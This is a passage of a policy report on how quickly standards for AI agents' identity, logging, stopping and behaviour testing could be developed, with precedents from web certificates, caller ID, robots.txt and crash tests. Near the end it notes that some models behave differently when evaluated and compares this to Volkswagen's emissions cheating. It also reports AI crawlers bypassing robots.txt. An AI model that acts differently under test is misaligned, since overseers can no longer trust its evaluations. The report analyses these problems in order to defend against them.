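It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. In July 2026, Josh Gottheimer's office announced that the House had put several of his proposals into the annual defence bill (*Gottheimer Champions Six Amendments and Other Key Priorities*, 2026). The headline mentions anti-drone technology, military students, border security and foreign surveillance technology, but not agents.

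Sabin reports that the September bill would give NIST one year to produce standards, but that year cannot start until the bill becomes law. If a reintroduced bill became law on 1 July 2027, which would be quick, the standards would be due in July 2028. If the purchasing rules then took as long as in the example above, they would bind contractors from about January 2030.

A bill can also lose time before any committee votes on it. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because they want to protect their own jurisdictions. Attaching a measure to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year, can be quicker. In November, lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports to the current bill.

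A deadline may also start too late to have much effect. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill of 22 October, is about protecting AI models from foreign copying. According to MeriTalk, it would give NIST 180 days to begin working with industry and require it to publish the resulting standards within a year of establishing them. The bill sets no deadline for establishing the standards, so NIST could take five years to do so and still comply.

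### How long earlier standards took

| Work | Start | End | Time | What was ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, an encryption standard | January 1997: NIST announces the project | November 2001 | 4 years 10 months | One algorithm, with worked examples for checking software |
| Post-quantum cryptography | December 2016: NIST calls for proposals | August 2024 | 7 years 8 months | Three standards, with more to follow |
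| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | January 2021: Congress orders it | January 2023 | 2 years 1 month | A voluntary framework without pass marks |
| EU AI Act standards | May 2023: the Commission requests them | Due April 2025, but still incomplete | 3 years 6 months so far | Drafts and some finished parts |
| A typical ISO standard | A proposal to the national members | Publication | About 3 years | A text that national bodies have approved |
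| An IETF example: DPoP, which ties a token to a key | March 2019: first draft | September 2023 | 4 years 6 months | A protocol specification |

The longest stage of the AES project was the attempt to break the candidate algorithms. After NIST wrote the rules and waited for entries, it and outside researchers spent more than two years attacking 15 algorithms and then five finalists. NIST chose the winner in October 2000 and took another 13 months to draft the standard, collect comments and get it approved.

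Quantum computers could eventually break much of today's encryption, so NIST called for proposals for post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods that should withstand such computers. It accepted 69 proposals as complete and took four and a half years to select four. In February 2022, more than five years after the call, a researcher showed how to break Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. A three-year deadline would have forced NIST to choose while Rainbow still looked sound.

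NIST spent most of its time on the AI Risk Management Framework consulting the public. It published a request for information, a concept paper and two drafts, and held workshops between them. It finished less than four weeks after its two-year deadline, but it had chosen an easier task, since a voluntary framework can leave disputed thresholds to its users. FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* reports that a House task force later wrote that the framework "only sets the theoretical baseline" and is not a standards document. The bill would require federal agencies to use the framework, which has been optional for them since 2023.

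The European committees had to start work before the AI Act was final. The Commission requested standards on ten subjects while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the text, which came out in mid-2024. The committees could not simply copy existing international standards, because many of those dealt with risks to the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC assigned small groups to finish the most delayed drafts and let a draft skip its last ballot if the previous vote was favourable. Skipping that ballot saves months but gives members one less chance to object.

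At ISO, the two main national ballots last 12 and 8 weeks, so most of the three years goes to writing and to settling comments between meetings. The IETF has no fixed timetable. DPoP was an individual proposal for about a year before the OAuth working group adopted it, and the group then revised it for more than three years. One change let servers demand a fresh proof, so that a thief with brief access to a device could not prepare proofs for later use.

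None of these projects produced a technical standard in 180 days, or even in a year. NIST could still meet the Stop Rogue AI Act's deadline with guidelines based on existing standards such as OAuth. But it could not invent a way to measure how many agents a search misses, test it in several laboratories and publish it within a year.

### The present pace for agents

NIST's identity project published its concept paper in February 2026 and its ten tenets in October, 264 days later. That is 84 days longer than the June amendment allowed for complete standards, and the tenets are only a list of principles in a blog post. The public had 56 of the 264 days to comment, and Biometric Update reports that the comments directly shaped the tenets.

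The identity project has not yet published its practice guide. In October 2020, the same NIST centre described a project on zero-trust security, in which a network checks every request instead of trusting whoever is inside. It released the first preliminary drafts after 20 months and the final guide after 56 months, in June 2025. If the identity project takes as long, counting from its concept paper, its preliminary drafts will appear in October 2027 and its final guide in October 2030. It may go faster because its first demonstrations cover a narrower subject.

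NIST has also been slow to produce the control overlays, with no public draft for agents 14 months after its concept paper. Some secondary sources expected that by the end of 2026 NIST would publish an interoperability profile, a document on how agents from different companies should work together. It doesn't appear to have come out by the start of December.

NIST can move faster on voluntary advice. It worked with the NSA and CISA to publish the ten practices on AI incidents five months after its May workshop. The practices describe what operators should do but include no way to measure whether they have done it, which would have required tests.

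A critic quoted by PYMNTS complains that NIST has responded to the rise of agents with "more RFIs [requests for information], more listening sessions, more convening". He has a point, since operators need instructions now. But skipping consultation would remove only part of the delay, because someone would still have to build example systems and compare results between laboratories.

### NIST's staff and money

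NIST had about 3,400 employees in 2024, most of whom work on measurement in other fields, such as chemistry and physics. It lost staff to dismissals and early retirement in 2025. Harold Booth and Bill Fisher co-wrote both the identity concept paper and the tenets, which suggests that few people are doing this work.

Reading and answering comments alone takes a lot of time. If the roughly 650 responses to the concept paper averaged 30 pages, one person reading 20 pages an hour would need 975 hours, or almost six months of full-time work, to read all 19,500 pages before answering any of them.

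For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An authorisation only sets how much Congress may later provide, so CAISI could receive much less.

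The draft would also give the centre more duties, including evaluating AI systems and monitoring AI progress, and would have NIST help run a new testbed. Warner's bill and the AI Cyber Defense Act would add more. If Congress passed several of these bills without new money, each deadline would be harder to meet because the same specialists would have to do all the work.

More money would pay for test environments, engineers and people to read comments. It would do less to settle disagreements between companies or to shorten the time outside experts need to find flaws. For example, hiring more project managers would not have enabled NIST to find the weakness in the Rainbow signature scheme on schedule.

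### Three doublings a year

By some estimates, the length of the tasks that agents can complete half the time doubles about every four months. If this pace continued for $t$ months, the length would grow by a factor of

$$2^{t/4}$$

If a standard took one year to develop, the length of task that agents can handle would double three times before it was finished, an eightfold increase. Over three years it would double nine times, a 512-fold increase. Suppose the buying agent can now handle a purchasing task that would take Dana an hour. After one year it could handle a task that would take her a full working day, and after three years one that would take her 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks.

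The result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If it were seven months, the factor after three years would be about 35 instead of 512. Nobody knows whether either trend will last three years, and a company would need an agent to succeed on far more than half of all tasks before letting it spend money unsupervised.

Still, even the slower pace would make some standards obsolete before they came out. A behaviour test built from one-hour tasks would not cover problems that arise over several weeks, such as an agent gradually losing track of a limit Dana set on the first day. Rules on human approval would also need revision, because Dana can imagine most of the steps when she approves a one-hour task, but not when she approves a 13-week one.

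Identity standards stay usable for longer, because a supplier checks a signature in the same way whether the agent behind it works for a minute or a month. The encryption standard AES has an even larger margin, because its shortest key has 128 bits and an attacker who tries every key has to search $2^{128}$ possibilities. If the attacker's computers became 512 times as fast, the search would take as long as searching $2^{119}$ keys does now, which is still far too long to be practical.

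Longer tasks put some strain on identity systems. An agent with 10-minute tokens needs one for a short order but 1,008 for a task that runs for a week. Dana may go on holiday or leave the company that week, so the authorisation server needs a rule for whether the agent can keep acting for her. More capable agents may also find more mistakes in the software that checks credentials. Vendors would then have to fix their products more often, even if the specification stayed the same.

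Logging falls in between. The fields for the agent, the person and the action can stay the same for years, but longer tasks produce more entries, and large groups of agents make it harder to tell which action caused a result.

A slow standard can therefore still be useful if it covers something that changes slowly. The AI Risk Management Framework came out two months after ChatGPT and contained little about the specific risks of such systems. NIST kept the framework and added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. Companies that had organised their work around the framework could keep using it, but they had waited 18 months for advice on the technology they were adopting.

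### Ways to go faster

NIST wrote that supplement as a profile, which selects and adapts parts of an existing document for a particular use. An October 2023 executive order gave the agency 270 days, and NIST met the deadline. This approach suits agent identity well. A profile of OAuth could require every buying agent's token to name both the person and the agent, to carry fewer rights when passed to a helper, and to expire within ten minutes. Existing software supports most of this.

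A profile inherits the gaps in the original standard. A profile of token exchange, for example, still could not cap the total that several helpers spend. Operators may also miss a gap because they take a document with "agent" in the title for a complete answer.

A standards body can publish guidance before it is certain by giving the guidance an expiry date. ISO can publish some specifications with less agreement than a full standard needs, review them after three years, and withdraw them or convert them to full standards within six. A one-year limit would be better for guidance on how agents behave. Companies would have to pay for each revision, and some would wait for the final version.

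An expiry date does little good if no replacement is ready. DES, the encryption standard that AES replaced, dated from 1977 and came up for review every five years. The government renewed it in 1993 despite growing doubts about its short key. In 1998, a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours. AES was still two years away in 1999, so NIST renewed DES again but advised users to move to a stronger variant.

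Developers can also adopt an open protocol first and have a standards body ratify it later. The Linux Foundation has launched a project for DNS-AID, the method of finding agents through the domain name system, with Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Infoblox among its first members. In May 2026, Techzine described DNS-AID as a draft under review at the IETF. Early use can reveal faults that a committee would miss, and companies that need to connect agents this year don't have to wait for ratification.

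However, early adopters may pick different protocols or get stuck on an old version. Verisign, which runs the .com registry, has proposed another DNS method for the same job, with two new record types. If the glove supplier publishes its agent under one method and the buying agent looks only for the other, it won't find the supplier's agent. Version changes caused a similar problem in Agent2Agent, where some providers still kept their agent cards at an address that the specification had dropped. Google had an easier time with post-quantum encryption because it could update Chrome automatically, whereas the glove supplier can't update its customers' agents that way. Google put an early version of the encryption into Chrome in 2023 and replaced it when NIST's final standard turned out to be incompatible.

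Finally, a regulator or purchaser can phase in its requirements. The Defense Department's certification programme began in November 2025, mostly with self-assessments, and adds stricter checks over three years. A purchaser of agents could require separate credentials and logs in the first year, timed stop drills in the second, and hijacking tests once laboratories can agree on the results. Operators would have time to prepare, and the purchaser could enforce the requirements that have reliable tests before the rest are ready.

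Companies may stop at the first stage, because credentials and logs are easier to test than behaviour. A company could then advertise its agent as compliant even though nobody had checked whether it could be hijacked. Vendors may also lobby to delay later stages, and if a purchaser keeps granting delays, everyone else will learn to wait. Fixed dates help only if the tests for each stage are ready in time.

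Profiles combined with staged requirements look best for identity and logging, because the underlying specifications exist and faults are fairly easy to detect. Interim guidance suits behaviour tests better, because any list of attacks will go out of date. Adopting a protocol before it is final makes most sense inside one company, which can replace every copy if the final version differs.

### What could be usable in one, two and four years

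The estimates below date from December 2026. They are inferred from the durations above and do not come from any standards body. A document is "usable" if an ordinary company could apply it with products it can buy.

| Part | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity inside one company | Draft practice guide with working examples | Profiles that major products support | Final guide and routine use |
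| Delegation between companies | Drafts and private agreements | Some final specifications | Use among large trading partners |
| Finding undeclared agents | Advice on combining searches | Agreed counting rules and trials with planted agents | First published test method |
| Limiting and stopping | Draft overlay for single agents | Final overlay and common rules for timing a stop | Stop times in many contracts |
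| Logging | Stable names for the main fields | Common fields for the person and the permission | Conformity tests for log formats |
| Behaviour under attack | Guidance on running and reporting tests | First comparison of laboratories on the same agent | Accepted methods for a few narrow tasks |
| Federal purchasing | Agency guidance at most | Standards, and perhaps a proposed rule, if Congress acts by mid-2027 | Binding terms in new contracts |

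Standards for identity inside one company and for logging are the most likely to arrive on time, with perhaps a three-in-four chance, because the work is under way and builds on existing software. The chance of an accepted behaviour test by the end of 2030 is closer to even. Laboratories would first have to run the same test on the same agent, find out why their results differ, and repeat the comparison, which could easily take two years after the first attempt.

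The table's estimate for undeclared agents is the least certain. The mathematics exists, and a company can already hide test agents in its own network, but no standards body appears to have begun work on a method. If work started in early 2027 and took as long as a typical ISO standard, it would finish in early 2030. Each year of delay in starting would push that date back a year, so starting early would help more than setting a tight deadline later.

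## Where earlier standards work helps and where it misleads

People who want standards for AI agents often point to older standards that worked. Infoblox recommends building on the domain name system. Taylor cites the federal program for validating cryptographic modules, which NIST has run since 1995. He believes it built a market for trustworthy modules. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests that a domain name and its web certificate can identify an agent, as they already identify a website.

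These comparisons are useful only if agents share the features that made the older standards work. Five questions help to check this.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer for the buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the thing tested the same tomorrow? | A change can make the result worthless | No, if the provider replaces the model |
| Does it react to being tested? | It may behave differently at work | Possibly |
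| Must it declare itself? | A check misses whatever stays silent | Inside the company, if credentials require it; on the open web, no |
| Can a gatekeeper refuse it? | A rule needs someone who can enforce it | Yes, the company's gateway and its suppliers can |
| Does someone pay when it fails? | Whoever bears the loss has a reason to prevent it | Usually the company, unless a contract shifts the loss |

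### Web certificates

A web certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the owner of a domain. To get one, the glove supplier applies to a certificate authority, which gives it a random value to publish on its website or in its DNS records. Once the authority finds the value there, it signs a certificate that ties the domain name to the supplier's public key. When Dana visits the site, her browser checks that the signature comes from an authority it trusts and that the server holds the matching private key.

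The system fails if an authority issues a certificate to the wrong applicant. In 2011, a hacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google and other organisations. Somebody used the Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within a month.

Google's engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, which makes false certificates easier to detect. Authorities enter new certificates in public logs, where entries can be added but not changed, as Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues explain in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (2026). Each log returns a signed receipt, and the main browsers reject certificates that lack receipts. A company can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. The logs don't prevent an authority from issuing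 a false certificate, but the company can find out within about a day.

Certificates are now almost universal. HTTP Archive found that over 98.8% of requests from mobile devices in 2025 used encrypted connections, which depend on certificates.

Criminals can get certificates too, because the basic check confirms only that the applicant controls the domain, even if the domain's name imitates another company's. eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* (2026) describes a recent case. Mimecast's *Encryption Is No Longer the Hallmark of A Secure Webpage* cites an industry count in which the share of phishing sites with encrypted connections rose from 10% in early 2017 to about 84% in late 2020.

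*PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) scanned 33,387 phishing pages between April and August 2026 and obtained certificate data for 95.4% of them, compared with 98.6% of 34,115 pages that had passed two screening services. These rates measure how often the scan retrieved a certificate, not whether each certificate was valid, but they suggest that having a certificate is almost no evidence that a site is honest. At these rates, if 1% of all sites were fraudulent, a site with a certificate would still have a 0.97% chance of being fraudulent.

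Certificate details don't help much either. Pelekoudas and colleagues compared 762 Danish phishing domains with popular and little-visited ones. The phishing domains differed from the popular sites but often resembled the little-visited ones, and no single feature separated them reliably. A supplier that screened customers' agents by certificate details would probably turn away small, honest firms as well as fraudsters.

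The age of a domain is more informative. Among sites with their own domain and a known registration date, Çolhak and colleagues found that 21% of the phishing domains were at most a week old, while 91.5% of the non-phishing domains were more than five years old. The glove supplier could therefore ask for extra proof when an order comes from an agent on a new domain. This would burden honest newcomers and miss fraudsters who had taken over an old domain.

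Certificates are a good model for verifying that an agent belongs to a company's domain. They help a little with finding agents. Padilla used certificate logs to look for tool servers, but an agent that only sends requests may have no public certificate and so not appear in the logs. Certificates don't limit what a properly identified agent orders.

Web certificates also show that a badge can mislead people. *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* reports that people often take the browser's padlock as a sign that a site is legitimate. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome in 2023, partly for this reason. A "verified agent" badge could mislead buyers in the same way.

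### Caller ID

Telephone fraudsters often display a false number, such as that of the victim's bank. In 2019, Congress passed a law calling for the rapid introduction of STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for authenticating caller ID. Olivia Trusty, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, says phone companies have been deploying it for roughly five years (*Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, 2026).

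The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how phone companies authenticate calls. The caller's phone company signs a message containing the calling number and a grade, and sends it with the call. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and a C means it has confirmed neither. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to block or label the call.

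The signature travels only over networks that use internet technology, so older equipment on the route can remove it. If a call crosses four networks and each has a 90% chance of passing the signature on, only about 66% of signed calls arrive with the signature. A chain of delegated tokens has the same weakness, because any system in it can drop the name of the person or the agent.

TransNexus, which sells robocall-prevention software, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. The share of calls that arrived signed rose from 42.3% in April 2026 (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026*, 2026) to 54.8% in August, the highest TransNexus has reported (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). The August shares for the three grades add up to only 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference. TNS (2026), which also sells call-protection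 services, reports that phone companies signed 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers in 2025 but only 17.5% between smaller ones.

On average, calls with better grades are less likely to be robocalls. In August, TransNexus classed 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, 3.8% with a B and 7.8% with a C, compared with 3.2% of all calls. But the grades are least reliable for the companies where recipients most need them. Among the ten phone companies with the highest share of robocalls, 71% of signed calls had an A.

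One reason is that the phone company that assigns the grade also earns money from the call. A caller-verification company argues, in a comment quoted by the FCC, that phone companies are paid for the volume of their traffic regardless of its integrity. Fraudsters can also look for the phone company with the weakest checks. TNS says some use SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and make bulk calls look like calls from ordinary mobile phones.

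A governance body can withdraw a phone company's right to sign calls, and other phone companies are supposed to refuse traffic from companies that carry many illegal calls. The FCC says many bad providers still remain, even though they appear easy to identify. In one analysis submitted to the agency, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of illegal calls. In May 2026, the FCC proposed that every phone company check the ownership, finances and legal record of each company it accepts calls from, monitor that company's traffic and act on what it finds. It also proposed stricter conditions for an A-level attestation.

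The FCC argues that vetting phone companies is more practical than vetting callers, because its database lists 10,872 providers while the United States has about 471 million phone lines. This reasoning also applies to agents. The glove supplier cannot examine every agent that its 5,000 customers run, but it could examine the organisations that issue the agents' credentials and refuse those with poor records.

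Caller-ID authentication supports verification and helps investigators trace a call to its source. It does little to help find agents that don't identify themselves. An unsigned call may come from a fraudster or from someone whose phone company has old equipment, so recipients can't refuse every unsigned call. Authentication controls behaviour only when somebody acts on the signature, and the company best placed to act may profit from not doing so.

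### Robots.txt

A website can use a text file, robots.txt, to list the pages that crawlers (programs that visit websites automatically) should avoid. Martijn Koster proposed the convention in 1994, and the IETF published a specification for it in 2022. Before visiting other pages, a crawler is supposed to fetch the file, find the rules that apply to its name and follow them. If it ignores the file, the site will normally send it the pages anyway.

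Search engines had good reasons to follow robots.txt, since they depended on websites' goodwill and the websites wanted visitors. AI crawlers have weaker reasons if they answer a user's question without sending the user to the site. In a 40-day experiment with 130 self-declared bots on one institution's websites, bots complied less often when the rules were stricter. Some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

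TollBit (2025), which sells websites a way to charge AI bots, reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* (2026) reports TollBit's finding that about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers reached forbidden pages on the European sites in its data in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure is a share of fetchers and the earlier ones are shares of requests, so comparing them can't establish whether compliance has changed since 2025.

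Bots vary widely around the average. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in the file. OpenAI says in its documentation that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because it fetches a page when a person asks a question. Perplexity says its equivalent bot generally ignores the file for the same reason, whereas Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it. TollBit counts every visit to a forbidden page as a bypass, regardless of the developer's stated policy.

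This disagreement is partly about what counts as a crawler. If Dana asks the buying agent to read one page of a supplier's site, under OpenAI's reasoning the agent would be much like her browser, while TollBit would count it as a bot. Both positions are plausible. A similar rule for agents has to specify which visits it covers before anyone can measure compliance.

The available compliance rates also cover only bots that testers can identify. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), developers first used purpose-built crawlers that declared their names, but AI traffic is shifting towards agents and headless browsers (browsers that software controls without a visible window). These can look like a person's browser. If the least compliant bots stopped declaring their names, the measured compliance rate would rise even though no bot had become more compliant.

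Some websites now rely on an intermediary to block crawlers. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked crawlers that it classes as "Training" or "Agent" from pages with advertisements on domains newly added to its service, while still allowing search crawlers, according to Search Engine Journal. The block stops even crawlers that would have ignored the file, but only if Cloudflare recognises them.

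Robots.txt is a useful precedent for controlling agents whose developers want to cooperate. It doesn't help find other agents, and it doesn't verify who is visiting, because anyone can use another bot's name. A company that uses the same approach for its own agents needs a gateway that refuses forbidden requests.

### Crash tests and electrical safety

Crash tests predict actual harm better than the other three cases do. In one test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, 40% of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, and instruments in a dummy driver record the forces on it. The institute's own research found that drivers of cars with the top rating in this test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest.

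Strong institutions support these tests. US manufacturers must certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the government can buy cars from dealers, test them and order a recall. Because the government tests ordinary production cars, manufacturers can't submit specially strengthened ones. Insurers also have a direct interest in accurate ratings because they pay for injuries.

Manufacturers still prepare for the test. In 2012, the institute introduced a harder version in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits the barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that side. In 2016, the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating on the driver's side. Only one performed equally well, and the institute began rating the passenger side soon afterwards.

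A car's software can detect some tests, whereas its steel frame can't detect a crash test. Volkswagen's diesel engines ran their full pollution controls when the software detected an official emissions test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted this in 2015 after researchers measured emissions during ordinary driving. The equivalent check for the buying agent would be to compare its test results with how it handles real orders.

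Electrical safety certification also began with insurers, who backed the first work of the American certifier Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 because faulty wiring caused fires. In a typical test, a laboratory applies more than 1,000 volts between an appliance's live parts and its metal case to see whether the insulation fails. The certifier's inspectors later visit the factory to check that it still makes the approved design. Large retailers often refuse uncertified products, and US workplace rules require certification for many kinds of electrical equipment.

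When engineers understand the cause of a failure, they can write a test quickly. After hoverboard batteries caught fire in late 2015, UL had safety requirements ready by February 2016, and the US product safety regulator told sellers to meet them. In July, companies recalled more than 500,000 hoverboards. Engineers already knew how lithium batteries overheat, but nobody can list all the ways an agent might break a rule.

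This approach can work for the parts of an agent system that behave like appliances. A fuse cuts the current when it gets too high, whatever the fault, and a spending limit in the gateway works much the same way. A laboratory can certify the limit with fixed tests, and an inspector can later check that the company hasn't changed it. Certified limits help with control, and factory visits are a useful model for verifying that the deployed version is the one the laboratory tested.

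The precedent misleads when applied to the model's behaviour. A concrete barrier is the same in every test, but an attacker who fails against an agent can write a better attack. A provider may also replace the model several times a year. Neither kind of test helps find undeclared agents, because testers can only test a product that its manufacturer has handed over or put on sale.

### Are agents just more software?

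When NIST announced its concept paper on agent identity, it asked what new problems agents bring compared with other software. Companies also answered a separate NIST request on agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds that the most common position in those filings, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend existing frameworks. Yet the filings also treated agents as categorically different from traditional software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority and lasting memory.

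The case for relying on earlier standards starts with the view that agents run like other software. In a section titled "Agents are workloads", a July 2026 draft on the website of the IETF (2026) defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model. On this view, an agent needs a name, a key and a set of permissions, as a database or a web server does. IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* likewise proposes using existing standards, such as OAuth, rather than defining new protocols. A draft under the name of the IETF's workload identity group has since replaced the original individual draft, which suggests that the group has taken up the idea.

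Experience with agents so far gives this view a good deal of support. NIST writes that many of the challenges it discusses have plagued identity management for decades. The shared credentials in the Hugging Face attack were a weakness security engineers knew about long before language models. Unpredictability isn't new to access control either. Companies can't predict everything their employees will do, but they still limit the damage with separate accounts, spending limits and second signatures.

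*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes the opposite case after reviewing about 80 sources. It argues that agents lack the stable features that identity systems depend on. The same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that identifies an agent can't guarantee how it will behave. Anyone with the model's weights can run many copies, and an agent may keep no memory from one session to the next. The paper concludes that agents need an identity infrastructure designed from first principles, and that engineering alone won't close the remaining gaps.

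One of those gaps is checking intent. A supplier can verify that Dana authorised an order for gloves, but no credential shows whether ordering 500 boxes was a sensible reading of her request. Another is responsibility in chains of delegation, which OAuth handles poorly beyond the first step. A further problem is that some models behave differently in evaluations, as OpenAI found, so a laboratory could test the right agent, with the right credential, and still get a misleading result.

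Otsuka and colleagues are persuasive about behaviour but claim too much about identity. They mainly compare agents with humans, while the IETF drafts compare agents with other software, which also has no body and is easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues' own review rates SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs, as ready for use. They also cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A company can fix these problems with existing standards.

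The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In a statement of support published by Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, GoDaddy's Jared Sine calls for standards that would let others identify an agent, find out who is responsible for it and check its credentials. Older standards are a sound basis for all three tasks. None of these tasks concerns whether the agent will choose an acceptable way to do its job. The precedents offer useful methods for judging or controlling that choice, such as surprise inspections and limits enforced outside the agent, but no test that an operator could adopt as is.

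| Question | Web certificates | Caller ID | Robots.txt | Crash and electrical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the thing tested the same tomorrow? | The certified name and key are, but the site's content can change | No; each call needs a new signature, and a phone company's customers change | No; developers can change a crawler at any time | Mostly, and inspectors can check |
| Does it react to being tested? | Not in the check of who controls the domain | Yes; fraudsters look for the phone company with the weakest checks | It can; a crawler may pose as a person's browser | The hardware doesn't, but manufacturers design for the test and software can cheat |
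| Must it declare itself? | In practice, because browsers warn about sites without a certificate | On internet-based networks, but about 45% of calls still arrive unsigned | No | Yes, because makers have to offer the product for sale |
| Can a gatekeeper refuse it? | Browser makers can reject an authority, but authorities rarely judge a site's honesty | Regulators and other phone companies can, but often act late | Only if the site or its network provider blocks the crawler | Yes: regulators, inspectors and retailers |
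| Does someone pay when it fails? | A careless authority can lose its business, but victims of fraud often bear their own losses | The victim usually does, though a phone company may face a fine | Usually only the website | Manufacturers pay for recalls and lawsuits, and insurers pay claims |
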